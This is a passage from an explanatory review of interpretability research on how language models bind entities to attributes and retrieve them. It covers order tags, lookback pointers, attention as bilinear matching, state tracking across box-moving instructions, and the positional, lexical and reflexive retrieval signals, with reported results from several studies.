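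In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, two to five components predicted both indices almost perfectly. Across 13 story patterns, in which different entities had different sets of relations, the predictions accounted for about 95% of the variation in the labels (R² ≈ 0.95). Plotted along the first two components, the attributes form a rough grid, with the entity index increasing in one direction and the relation index in another. Dai and colleagues call each grid position a *cell*.

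The evidence that the second axis encodes *order* is weaker than the evidence for the first. Names vary from story to story, so the entity index can't stand for a particular person. But in the published examples from each domain, the relations are always numbered the same way, with birthplace first, then current home, loved city and disliked city. The second axis could therefore encode the relation's meaning rather than its order.

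Dai and colleagues tested the effect of word order by shuffling the relations for the second and third entities while keeping each relation's number. Predictions carried over between the original and shuffled stories with an R² of about 0.8. This rules out simple position within the sentence, but "birthplace" is still relation 1 in both versions, so the result could reflect either the relation's number or its meaning. In another test, attributes with similar relations, such as three disliked jobs, had similar coordinates, so at least part of the axis seems to reflect meaning. Introducing the same relations in different orders across stories would separate the two explanations.

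### Moving from one cell to the next

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to infer from the example that the relation is where someone lives, then apply it to Jose. They propose that the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token, and retrieves the attribute in the matching cell.

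Suppose the question gives Phoenix as the example instead. The relation index is now 1, the entity index is 2, and the answer is Austin. To move the question one cell to the right, the experimenter first averages the difference in grid coordinates between activations with relation index 2 and those with relation index 1:

s = mean(Wh₂) − mean(Wh₁),

where W projects an activation onto the PLS components. Adding αWᵀs to the activation at "Phoenix" in the question should change its relation index from 1 to 2 but leave Jose's entity index alone. The question then points to (2, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2), and the answer should become Berlin. In an example from the paper, this shift redirects a question about where a brush was manufactured from China to France, where it was designed.

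Such shifts lowered the original answer's logit and raised the expected answer's in all five domains and both models. The same happened when Dai and colleagues shifted the entity index at the queried name, or either index at the last token. They chose α by searching between 0.4 and 1.6 and report the results as changes in logits, so it isn't clear how often the shifts changed the model's final answer. In a separate test, disturbing the activations within the subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while comparable disturbances along random directions had little or no effect.

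They also mapped the cells directly by sampling 10,000 points in the plane of the first two components and moving the activation of each attribute in the story towards them. At each point, they recorded that attribute's logit when it was the right answer. The logit was highest near the attribute's own cell and fell off smoothly around it. Colouring each point by the attribute with the highest logit produces a map of regions with clear borders.

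This map combines separate experiments, one for each attribute, and its borders mark where two of the resulting curves cross. It shows that the model has trouble finding "Berlin" once its activation has moved away from its usual cell, but not that "Berlin" would become the answer to another cell's question after moving there. The index shifts are better evidence for such redirection, though they change the question rather than the stored attribute.

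Dai and colleagues also argue that the grid has the same structure in every domain, displaced by a constant vector. A projection learned on one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another, and adding the average difference between the two domains improved the predictions. But they calculated this difference separately for each cell, so choosing which vector to add requires already knowing the indices being predicted. They acknowledge that the vectors may contain information about the indices, and in some cases the vectors alone predicted the indices better than the original activations did. The test therefore provides little support for a shared grid. On real documents, too, their projection worked better for texts that resembled its training texts.

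### A numbered list of facts

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* proposes a simpler arrangement. Zhou writes the activation h at the end of a question q about a text C as

h(C, q) = c(C) + a(p) + ε.

The vector c(C) is common to all questions about the text, p is the order index of the fact that the question asks about, a(p) is that fact's *address*, and ε is an error that should be small. The addresses are the same for all texts. The question determines a position in the list, and what is stated there depends on the text.

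The equation predicts that switching from a question about Alice to one about Bob should change the activation by a(2) − a(1) if Alice's fact comes first, and by the opposite vector if Bob's does. A code for names would not predict this. Zhou measured the changes with cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Changes for new names had an average cosine of 0.93 with the expected vector in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama. When he reversed the order of the facts, the average vectors nearly reversed, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

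He then replaced the whole activation at the end of a question with one from an unrelated text. If the unrelated text's question was about its third fact, the model should give the third fact from its own text. The model gave the fact with the matching rank from its own text in 80.9, 72.0 and 51.3 percent of cases. At this layer, the activation mostly determines which fact the model will read, and not yet what the answer is.

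The error term is not always small, though. Addresses accounted for 66 percent of the variation between questions about the same text in Qwen, 49 percent in Llama and only 29 percent in Gemma. The shared vectors also work only in a narrow range of layers. In one test with Gemma, their success rate fell from 44.3 percent at one layer to zero at the next. The vectors were less reliable in short paragraphs with varied wording than in lists of the same facts. They produced the intended answer in 44.5 percent of cases for paragraphs and 80.5 percent for lists in Qwen, 42.4 and 52.2 percent in Gemma, and 14.0 and 29.3 percent in Llama. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the rate for lists varied between 34.6 and 84.1 percent, with no upward trend as size increased.

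### Do the two axes add?

A numbered list and a grid make different predictions about texts such as this one:

1. Alice eats the apple.
2. Alice carries the pear.
3. Bob eats the plum.
4. Bob carries the peach.

On a regular grid, moving from Alice to Bob and moving from "eats" to "carries" are independent steps, and adding them takes a question about the apple to the peach. In a numbered list, the change of person is a(3) − a(1), the change of relation is a(2) − a(1), and the joint change is a(4) − a(1). The first two add up to the third only if

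a(4) − a(3) = a(2) − a(1),

that is, if the step from the third address to the fourth has the same length and direction as the step from the first to the second.

Zhou found that the joint change produced the intended answer in 68.5 percent of cases in Qwen, 57.1 percent in Gemma and 26.0 percent in Llama, while the sum did so in 43.8, 44.0 and 18.8 percent. The difference between the two vectors, which is the interaction between person and relation, was 51 to 59 percent as long as the joint change. The numbered list partly predicts the direction of this interaction, but much of the interaction has another source. The average cosine between the interaction and the prediction was 0.38 to 0.47, compared with −0.02 after shuffling the ranks.

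This does not refute the grid, because the two indices can be almost perfectly readable from a few directions while interacting strongly in others. Dai and colleagues also fitted the grid to the attribute tokens, whereas Zhou studied the end of the question.

Addition works better in another of Zhou's tests, which uses facts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." A question can ask whom Alice loves or who loves Bob, so questions differ in which fact they concern and which of its two participants is missing. Fitting a separate average for every combination accounted for 82, 65 and 70 percent of the variation in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Adding one vector for the fact and another for which participant is missing accounted for 77, 58 and 63 percent, so the interaction contributes only 5 to 7 percentage points.

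### Spacing and curvature

The measured addresses are unevenly spaced and do not lie on a straight line. Even spacing along a line would have made the list easy to extend. In Zhou's lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. This crowding may contribute to the blurred order information that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in the middle of long lists. The addresses also spread out in several directions. If they lay on a straight line, one direction would account for all the variation among them, but the best two together account for only 58 percent in Qwen, 84 percent in Gemma and 77 percent in Llama.

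The grid may also be bent, although Dai and colleagues did not measure its curvature. They found that PLS could predict relabelled indices such as 1, 3, 9, 27 almost as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, and concluded that the models encode order and not exact numbers. That result is compatible with many shapes. If the four relations lay evenly along a straight line, a linear prediction of 1, 3, 9, 27 would still reach an R² of 0.84. If they were bent through three dimensions, a linear prediction could fit any four numbers, in order or not. In some domains, cells were also missing from the two-dimensional map. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to cells that overlap in two dimensions but may be separate in more.

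Tables have two order indices, row and column, that can be compared. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged the activations for each row and column of synthetic tables. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation between columns. For rows, one direction was enough in the middle layers of Qwen3, but three or four were needed in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar tested what probes could read from the activations, not what the models' answers depended on. Still, the difference between rows and columns suggests that two order indices in the same text need not have the same shape.

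### From an address to an answer

Whatever the exact shape, addition alone can't explain how adding a vector to an address changes the answer. Suppose "first" and "second" are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the model returns the fact with the nearest address. Moving a question from 0 to 0.4 has no effect, but moving it another 0.4 changes the answer from coffee to stone. If the answer were a linear function of the position, combining two steps that had no effect individually wouldn't change it.

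The same holds in any number of dimensions. The squared distance from a question's activation h (after subtracting the text's common vector) to an address a(k) is

‖h − a(k)‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h · a(k) + ‖a(k)‖².

The first term is the same for every fact, so the nearest address is the one with the largest value of h · a(k) − ½‖a(k)‖². Each score is a linear function of h plus a constant. The nonlinearity comes from choosing the largest, which divides the space into cells with straight borders. The models' own logits change gradually near a border, as Dai and colleagues observed, but the top answer switches.

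Under this rule, crowding makes errors more likely. Zhou shows that if the activation contains random noise with standard deviation σ in each direction, the chance of reaching the intended fact among n facts lies between

1 − (n − 1)Q(d/2σ) and 1 − Q(d/2σ),

where d is the distance from that fact's address to its nearest neighbour and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With four facts and d = 4σ, the chance is between 93 and 98 percent. Halving the distance lowers it to between 52 and 84 percent. In lists of four, six and eight facts, d accounted for 82 percent of the variation in success within each model. The nearest-address rule is an assumption of Zhou's proof, however, and he did not derive it from the models' attention weights.

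## How does a model look up the attribute when a question is asked?

The nearest-address rule specifies which fact a model should read out, but not how the model compares a question with the stored facts. In a transformer, attention does this by multiplying queries with keys, so a model can add tags to items and still use those tags to find them.

### Matching two tags

Let x be the activation at the question and y the activation at a stored item. The layer computes the query W_Q x and the key W_K y. Leaving out the division by √d, the attention score is

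(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀMy, where M = W_QᵀW_K.

Each term of the score is a coordinate of x times a coordinate of y times a weight from the matrix M, which is the same for every text.

Suppose activations have four coordinates: red, blue, the tag for label 0 and the tag for label 1. In "the square is red, the circle is blue", the activation at "red" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the activation at "blue" is (0, 1, 0, 1). Each is the sum of a colour and a tag. A question about the square carries the square's tag, (0, 0, 1, 0), and a question about the circle carries (0, 0, 0, 1). Let M multiply matching tag coordinates by 4 and colour coordinates by 0.

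| Text | Question about | Score of "red" | Score of "blue" | Weight on "red" | Weight on "blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The square is red, the circle is blue | square | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The square is red, the circle is blue | circle | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The square is blue, the circle is red | square | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The square is blue, the circle is red | circle | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

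If the values contain only the colours, the model retrieves 0.98 red + 0.02 blue for the first question. The score of "red" is high in the first and last rows and low in the other two. In the earlier example with two signs, no linear probe could separate this pattern, but a product could.

The layer scores each stored item with a function that multiplies the question's activation, x, by the item's activation, y. This score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each activation when the other is fixed. A weighted sum, u · x + w · y, would not work because the term u · x would be the same for every stored item and would cancel when the layer turned scores into weights. The model would then attend to the same item whatever the question was.

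When both activations are sums, the score contains a product for every pair of their parts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this out for activations made of many concept vectors, where each pair contributes the product of the two concepts' strengths, multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights. Lookup by tag works well if M makes the products of tags large and the products involving content small.

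Attention can learn such a lookup. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head on sets of 16 items. Each item was the sum of two random codes, a label (one of ten) and some noise, and the question contained the two codes of one item. With binary codes, the head retrieved the right label 99 percent of the time. Swapping both codes between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other.

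The same division between adding and multiplying appears in work on images. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) treats the activation at each image patch as the sum of a feature part and a binding part. It uses a probe that multiplies the activations of two patches to predict whether they belong to the same object.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

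In the numerical example, the question already had the right tag, but a real model has to put it there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question asks what one character believes is in one of the containers. Neither character sees what the other does, so the right answer is "coffee" for Carla and the cup, and "unknown" for Bob and the cup. The model therefore has to bind a character, a container and a drink together.

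According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first, second or later of its kind. The model then uses a mechanism they call a *lookback*. It copies a piece of reference information, such as "character 2", to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token alongside some content, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. The pointer produces a query that matches the address's key, and attention then copies the payload to the later token.

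Having two copies suits a model that processes text from left to right. When the model reaches "coffee", the question hasn't appeared yet, so the model stores an address there that it could use to answer many different questions. For the question about Carla and the cup, the model needs two lookbacks, both from the final token to "coffee".

| Lookback | Pointer | Address at "coffee" | Payload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
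| Binding | character 2, container 2 | character 2, container 2 | drink 2 |
| Answer | drink 2 | drink 2 | the word "coffee" |

The payload of the binding lookback becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. The model first selects the relevant drink, then retrieves its name.

The account is less clear about how the model arrives at the answer "unknown". A question about Bob and the cup gives the pointer "character 1, container 2", which half matches each drink. If each matching part adds 4 to the score, a full match scores 8. Here both drinks score 4, so attention would divide evenly between them. The model usually answers such questions correctly, so something must detect that there is no full match. Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode for the mechanism has no branch for this case.

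### Testing the lookbacks

Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues took a second story with new drinks. It introduced Carla and the cup first, so the right answer, "tea", was drink 1. They copied the activation at the final token, a colon, from this story into the run on the original story.

Copying the activation after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, while copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to the original question and does not appear in the second story, but it is drink 1 in the original. The activation in these layers must therefore contain something like "drink 1" and not yet the word itself. The answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

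The next test, of the addresses, used a second story with the same characters, containers and drinks as the original but with its two sentences in reverse order. Replacing the activation at "beer" with the activation at "beer" in the second story kept the word the same but gave it the addresses and payload of the second drink. Doing this for both drinks made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee", most reliably between layers 33 and 38.

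Prakash and colleagues swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers to find the source of the copies. When they froze the activations at the drinks, so that the addresses could not change, the answer switched to the other drink in layers 20 to 34. When they let those activations update, the answer mostly stayed the same because the pointer and the address changed together, like the two sets of tags in Feng and Steinhardt's double swap.

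Patching gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in Qwen the results were also similar for stories with three characters. Stories from BigToM, an existing benchmark about beliefs, gave similar results in similar layers of Llama-3-70B. However, the directions that encoded the pointer in BigToM differed considerably from those in the simple stories, so directions found in one kind of text can't be relied on to locate the pointer in another. For longer lists, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, report that a position-only account agreed with models' behaviour 44 percent of the time, while an account with two additional mechanisms agreed 95 percent of the time.

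Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows what is in the cup and the answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a *visibility lookback*. In their account, the model gives a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. They suspect that the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character but could not establish this with only two characters.

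Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, only copying both sets changed it. They attribute this gap to a mismatch between pointer and address. The evidence for this lookback is weaker than for the other two. Copying both sets replaces every token that could have carried the new information, so it should work under almost any mechanism, and a gradual transfer from the sentence to the question could also produce the gap.

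These tests replace activations, which changes the queries, keys and values together. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, changed the queries and keys separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. The model saw a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and had to name the letter inside the star. A second run used a different strip and asked about another shape, such as the heart.

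Copying the queries of eight heads from the second run made the model give the letter inside the heart in its own strip in 81.0 percent of cases. Copying the image's keys from the second run, also for eight heads, directed it to where the star had been in the second strip (83.1 percent). Copying both directed it to where the heart had been in the second strip (95.0 percent). Bilinear matching predicts these three outcomes, since the query determines which shape is matched and the keys determine where the match is found. The arithmetic is the same as for order tags, although here the model matches on the shape itself.

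This model also finds a location before it reads the content. When the matching heads read the second image's values, the answer stayed the same in 95.4 percent of cases. Other heads carried the location to the final token, where the model read the letter several layers later.

### When the text changes who has what

In the stories about Bob and Carla, every container is filled once, but many texts describe a situation and then change it. If a watch goes into Box 1 and a jar comes out of Box 2, the model could update a record of all the boxes after each sentence, or it could work out the answer from the sentences when it reads the question.

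In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with texts about seven boxes. Each text described the initial contents, gave up to 12 instructions to put, remove or move objects, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and most of their detailed results come from CodeLlama.

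They first trained linear probes on the activation at the final "the". One set predicted the location of every object, and another predicted only whether each object was in the box the question was about. On objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30 percent accuracy in CodeLlama, where chance was about 12 percent. The second set reached nearly 90 percent, where chance was 50 percent. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

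The model might instead update its representation of a box's contents at each instruction that changes them. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read a box's current contents from the last layer's activations at the box's number in each instruction. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were there. At the final "the", the figures were 63 and 57 percent.

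The model also did not seem to process the instructions one at a time at the final token. If it did, the box's contents before the last instruction should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues did not find this order, and concluded that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it has identified which box the question is about.

This is good evidence against a complete record of the boxes at any one of the tokens they tested. It is weaker evidence that the model does no updating at all, because a linear probe at a single token would miss a record made up of matching tags at several tokens. CodeLlama was also poor at the full task. After one instruction that affected a box, it listed exactly the right contents only 12.6 percent of the time, even excluding empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B managed about 91 percent when the prompt included two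 worked examples, but the probing experiments did not use worked examples. A model that solved the task reliably might use a different method.

Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion by patching. In one of their three-box texts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and an instruction then swaps the two. A model that updated its record would attach the sock to Box R right after the swap. Their alternative is that the original labels stay in place and the model changes the label it looks for:

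R has label 0 → the swap turns 0 into 1 → the object with label 1 is the sock.

In Gemma 2 9B, copying the activation at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box. Copying the activation at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect, and it affected the answers about all three boxes. Information about the sock also went directly to the answer from its first mention in the text. These results fit the idea that the model changes the label when the question is asked, though most of the experiments tested only a single swap.

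### Adding and removing objects

Tang and colleagues found that a model processes an instruction to put an object in a box much as it processes the original description of the box's contents. Attention heads at the box's number record which object goes with it, and heads at the end of the text use this information to find the object by its order index. Different heads attach the object to the box in the two cases, but the order information is encoded along largely the same directions. CodeLlama often fails to combine the two sources. It names either the object originally in the box or the one added later, but rarely both.

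Removing an object works differently. Tang and colleagues compared the removed object's rank among the model's possible next words with and without the removal instruction. The instruction lowered the object's rank relative to other objects in the text. The drop was largest when the instruction removed the object from the box being asked about, but the rank also fell when the object was removed from another box.

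They then trained probes to tell whether each object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. The probes worked at both the object and the box number in the instruction. But the removed object reappeared in the answer only when they erased the directions the probes used at the object. The tag that matters therefore seems to mean "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is gone from Box 2".

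This is a failure to bind the removal to the box. It could not show up in the original task because every object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three situations where the difference matters and counted how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
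| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is ambiguous because a reader might assume that the instruction gave the wrong box number, but the second doesn't have this ambiguity. In both, erasing the tag at the object in the best single layer restored the missing object in 59 to 74 percent of failures. In the third, it did so in only 24 percent of failures for CodeLlama and 50 percent for Llama, probably because the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

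The model handles a move by combining the two operations, marking the object as removed and the new box as containing it. If the removal tag always took precedence, the model could never name a moved object in its new box. The larger model's near-perfect score on the peach shows that later information can override the tag, but Tang and colleagues did not fully work out how the tag lowers an object's rank.

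### Is attention itself a form of binding?

In all of these cases, a key marks where something belongs and a value holds what is there. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention is a soft version of *role-filler binding*, in which a system combines each role, such as "subject", with the content that fills it. Keys would be the roles, values would be the fillers, and queries would be requests for a role. The residual stream would hold the sum of many role-filler pairs.

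Part of this is a mathematical identity for a simplified kind of attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, consider attention without the *softmax*, the step that exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. Each value then simply gets its score as its weight, and the output is

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q.

The product vⱼkⱼᵀ is an *outer product*, a matrix that contains each coordinate of the value multiplied by each coordinate of the key. The sum in brackets is a tensor product representation, with the keys as roles and the values as fillers.

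This example shows that it records the pairing. The values are red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and the keys are (1, 0) for label 0 and (0, 1) for label 1. The square has label 0 in both texts.

| Text | First row of the matrix | Second row | Matrix times (1, 0), the query for label 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The square is red, the circle is blue | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0), red |
| The square is blue, the circle is red | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1), blue |

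Both matrices are plain sums over pairs, yet they differ, because multiplying each colour by its tag ties the two together before the addition.

Standard transformers keep every key and value separately instead of computing this matrix, and the softmax makes each item's weight depend on the scores of all the others. If the right item scores 4 and a similar one scores 2, the simplified version mixes their values in a ratio of two to one, while the softmax gives the right one 88 percent of the weight. The simplified version also has a fixed capacity, while a standard transformer's store grows with the text. At most d keys with d coordinates can be perpendicular to each other, so with more than d items, the retrieved values start to mix.

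Role-filler binding is an analogy for standard attention, and it fits retrieval better than storage. The lookback experiments support the idea that some keys act like roles and some values like fillers. But a head adds only the retrieved values to the residual stream. In the numerical example with two tags, it adds 0.98 red + 0.02 blue, which doesn't include the tag that selected red. If the same head retrieved the colours of two shapes at one token, it would add both colours without recording which shape each belonged to, unless something else in the values distinguished them. The arithmetic of attention doesn't guarantee that the residual stream contains roles multiplied by fillers.

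Dhayalkar says the correspondence is approximate in real models and expects it to be closest when the keys are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on a few tokens. He proposes inserting known role-filler pairs into a model and measuring how well each role retrieves its filler as the number of pairs grows, but he reports no experiments.

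## What happens when many entities must be kept apart?

The clearest evidence for tags and order codes comes from short lists, but models can also answer questions about long ones. In their ICLR 2026 conference slides, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 98 percent as they added entities, even though the models relied less on order of mention. Something else must therefore help a model find the right entity in a long list.

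### One patch, three predictions

The texts in *Mixing Mechanisms* consist of *groups* of two or three items that belong together, as in "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." A question such as "What does Tim love?" names one item and asks for another from the same group, the *target*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the activation at the final token can lead to the target in three ways:

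- The *positional mechanism* uses the group's order index. The activation encodes "fourth group", and the model retrieves the target from that group.
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question. The activation encodes "Tim", and the model retrieves the target from the group that contains Tim.
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the target itself. The activation encodes where to find "tea", and the model follows the pointer to that word in the text.

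Normally, all three clues lead to "tea". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the final token's activation from a run on a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" In this text, the question is about the second group and contains the word "Ann", and the answer is "pie". In the original text, these three clues lead to three different groups.

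| Signal in the copied activation | Group it selects in the original text | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional: second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical: Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive: pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Tim loves tea | tea |

The patch works only at the right layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the final token collects this information in layers 16 to 18, and soon afterwards its activation contains the answer word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched at the last layer before retrieval, which they located separately for each model.

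### Position fades in the middle of the list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated when the copied activation pointed to one of the first or last groups, and the model usually gave the item from that position. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers there matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the one the positional signal indicated. For example, a signal for the tenth group might retrieve an item from the ninth or the twelfth.

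Linear probes showed the same blurring. They easily identified the first and last groups from the activations, but the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list got longer. In Zhou's shorter lists, by contrast, the addresses were closest together at the end.

The mechanism that took over in the middle was mainly the reflexive one when the target came first in its group, and mainly the lexical one when it came last. Both contributed when the target was between two other items.

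The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on eight more tasks, including ones about laboratory experiments and Python dictionaries. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models. Choosing the wording of each group at random from 12 variants made little difference.

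Lists with more groups also contain more tokens, which alone could blur the order code. To check this, the researchers added filler to lists of 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

### Why a model needs a pointer to the answer

A pointer to the answer makes sense because a token can only receive information from earlier tokens. Without this constraint, the pointer would seem redundant, since the model must already have found the answer in order to point to it.

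Suppose the text states that Tim loves tea. The model has already read "Tim" when it reaches "tea", so the activation at "tea" can include information about "Tim". The model can then answer "What does Tim love?" through the lexical mechanism, using "Tim" as a query and finding the match at "tea".

The reverse question, "Who loves tea?", can't work the same way. The target is now "Tim", but the model processed "Tim" before it reached "tea", so nothing at "Tim" can match a query for "tea". According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model solves this in three steps:

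1. While reading the list, it copies a pointer to "Tim" from "Tim" to "tea".
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model fetches the pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the final token.
3. The final token follows the pointer back to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

This account predicts that the word in the question needs to attend to the list only for the reverse question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the target was at the start of a group, blocking attention from the question's word to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the target was at the end of a group, accuracy was still 90 percent after they blocked attention from the question's word to all the listed items in every layer.

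The patching experiment alone can't show that the reflexive signal is a pointer, because the model would also answer "pie" if the copied activation contained the word itself. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't appear in the original. A copied word should make the model answer "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to refer to in the original text.

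When patched at the layer just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", which was absent from the text, and relied on the imprecise positional signal instead. The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can output words missing from the text. The model therefore carries a pointer before retrieval and the answer itself afterwards.

### Adding the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's score for the target in each group. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The score for group i in a list of n is

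Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R].

A bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one group. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the group that the positional signal selects. Its width depends on the place in the list:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ.

The lexical and reflexive weights can differ from group to group, while the positional term has a single weight. With 20 groups, there are 44 numbers to fit. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

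The area under the Gaussian is fixed, so its peak gets lower as it widens. This alone can make the lexical mechanism dominate in the middle of the list, even if the weights stay the same. An illustrative case has w_pos = 10, w_lex = 4, no reflexive term, and a lexical signal that selects group 20.

| Positional signal selects | Width σ | Probability of that group | Probability of group 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
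| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Group 10 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

In the second row, most of the remaining probability goes to groups near the tenth, as in the models' own mistakes.

To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices and averaged the probabilities. They used 70 percent of these averages for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. They measured fit with the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, averaged over the three places a target can have in its group.

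| Account | Similarity to the model |
| --- | --- |
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position selecting exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Position alone, spread over nearby groups | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position alone, selecting exactly one group | 0.44 |

These figures measure how similar an account's probabilities are to the model's, not the share of predictions that are correct. If the model gives a group a probability of 0.2 and an account gives it a probability of 1, the similarity is 0.39. A purely positional account can therefore score worse than a uniform guess.

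Letting the positional signal spread raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. Much of the old account's failure therefore came from assuming that the positional signal is exact.

How much each added term improves the fit depends on the target's place in its group, as the earlier results suggest. Removing the reflexive term lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69 for targets at the start of a group, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 for those at the end. Removing the lexical term has almost no effect at the start but lowers the similarity at the end to 0.75. The full formula fits Qwen2.5 7B nearly as well, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks.

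The formula adds the signals, but they also affect each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the positional signal at group 6 and the reflexive signal at group 14 while moving the lexical signal along the list. When the lexical signal was close to group 6, it grew stronger and the positional signal grew weaker. When it was close to group 14, the reflexive signal suppressed it. At larger distances, the lexical and positional signals did not affect each other.

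These interactions must contribute little to the average behaviour. When the researchers replaced the Gaussian with the model's measured positional scores but still added the other two terms, similarity reached 0.96 to 0.98. That leaves at most 0.04 for everything the formula omits, though averaging over 150 patches could hide larger interactions in individual texts.

The patches create the conflicts between signals in these experiments, whereas in ordinary text the signals agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal select the same group as the lexical or reflexive signal, the model consistently gave that group's item. This helps explain how accuracy can remain high even though each signal is unreliable on its own.

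### Separating order from word identity in queries and keys

If attention finds the answer by both order and word identity, its queries and keys should contain both kinds of information. Lee and colleagues, who trained a single attention head on sets of 16 items, also developed a way to find the directions that encode each kind. They multiply queries by keys, average the products over pairs that match in some respect, and subtract the average over pairs that don't.

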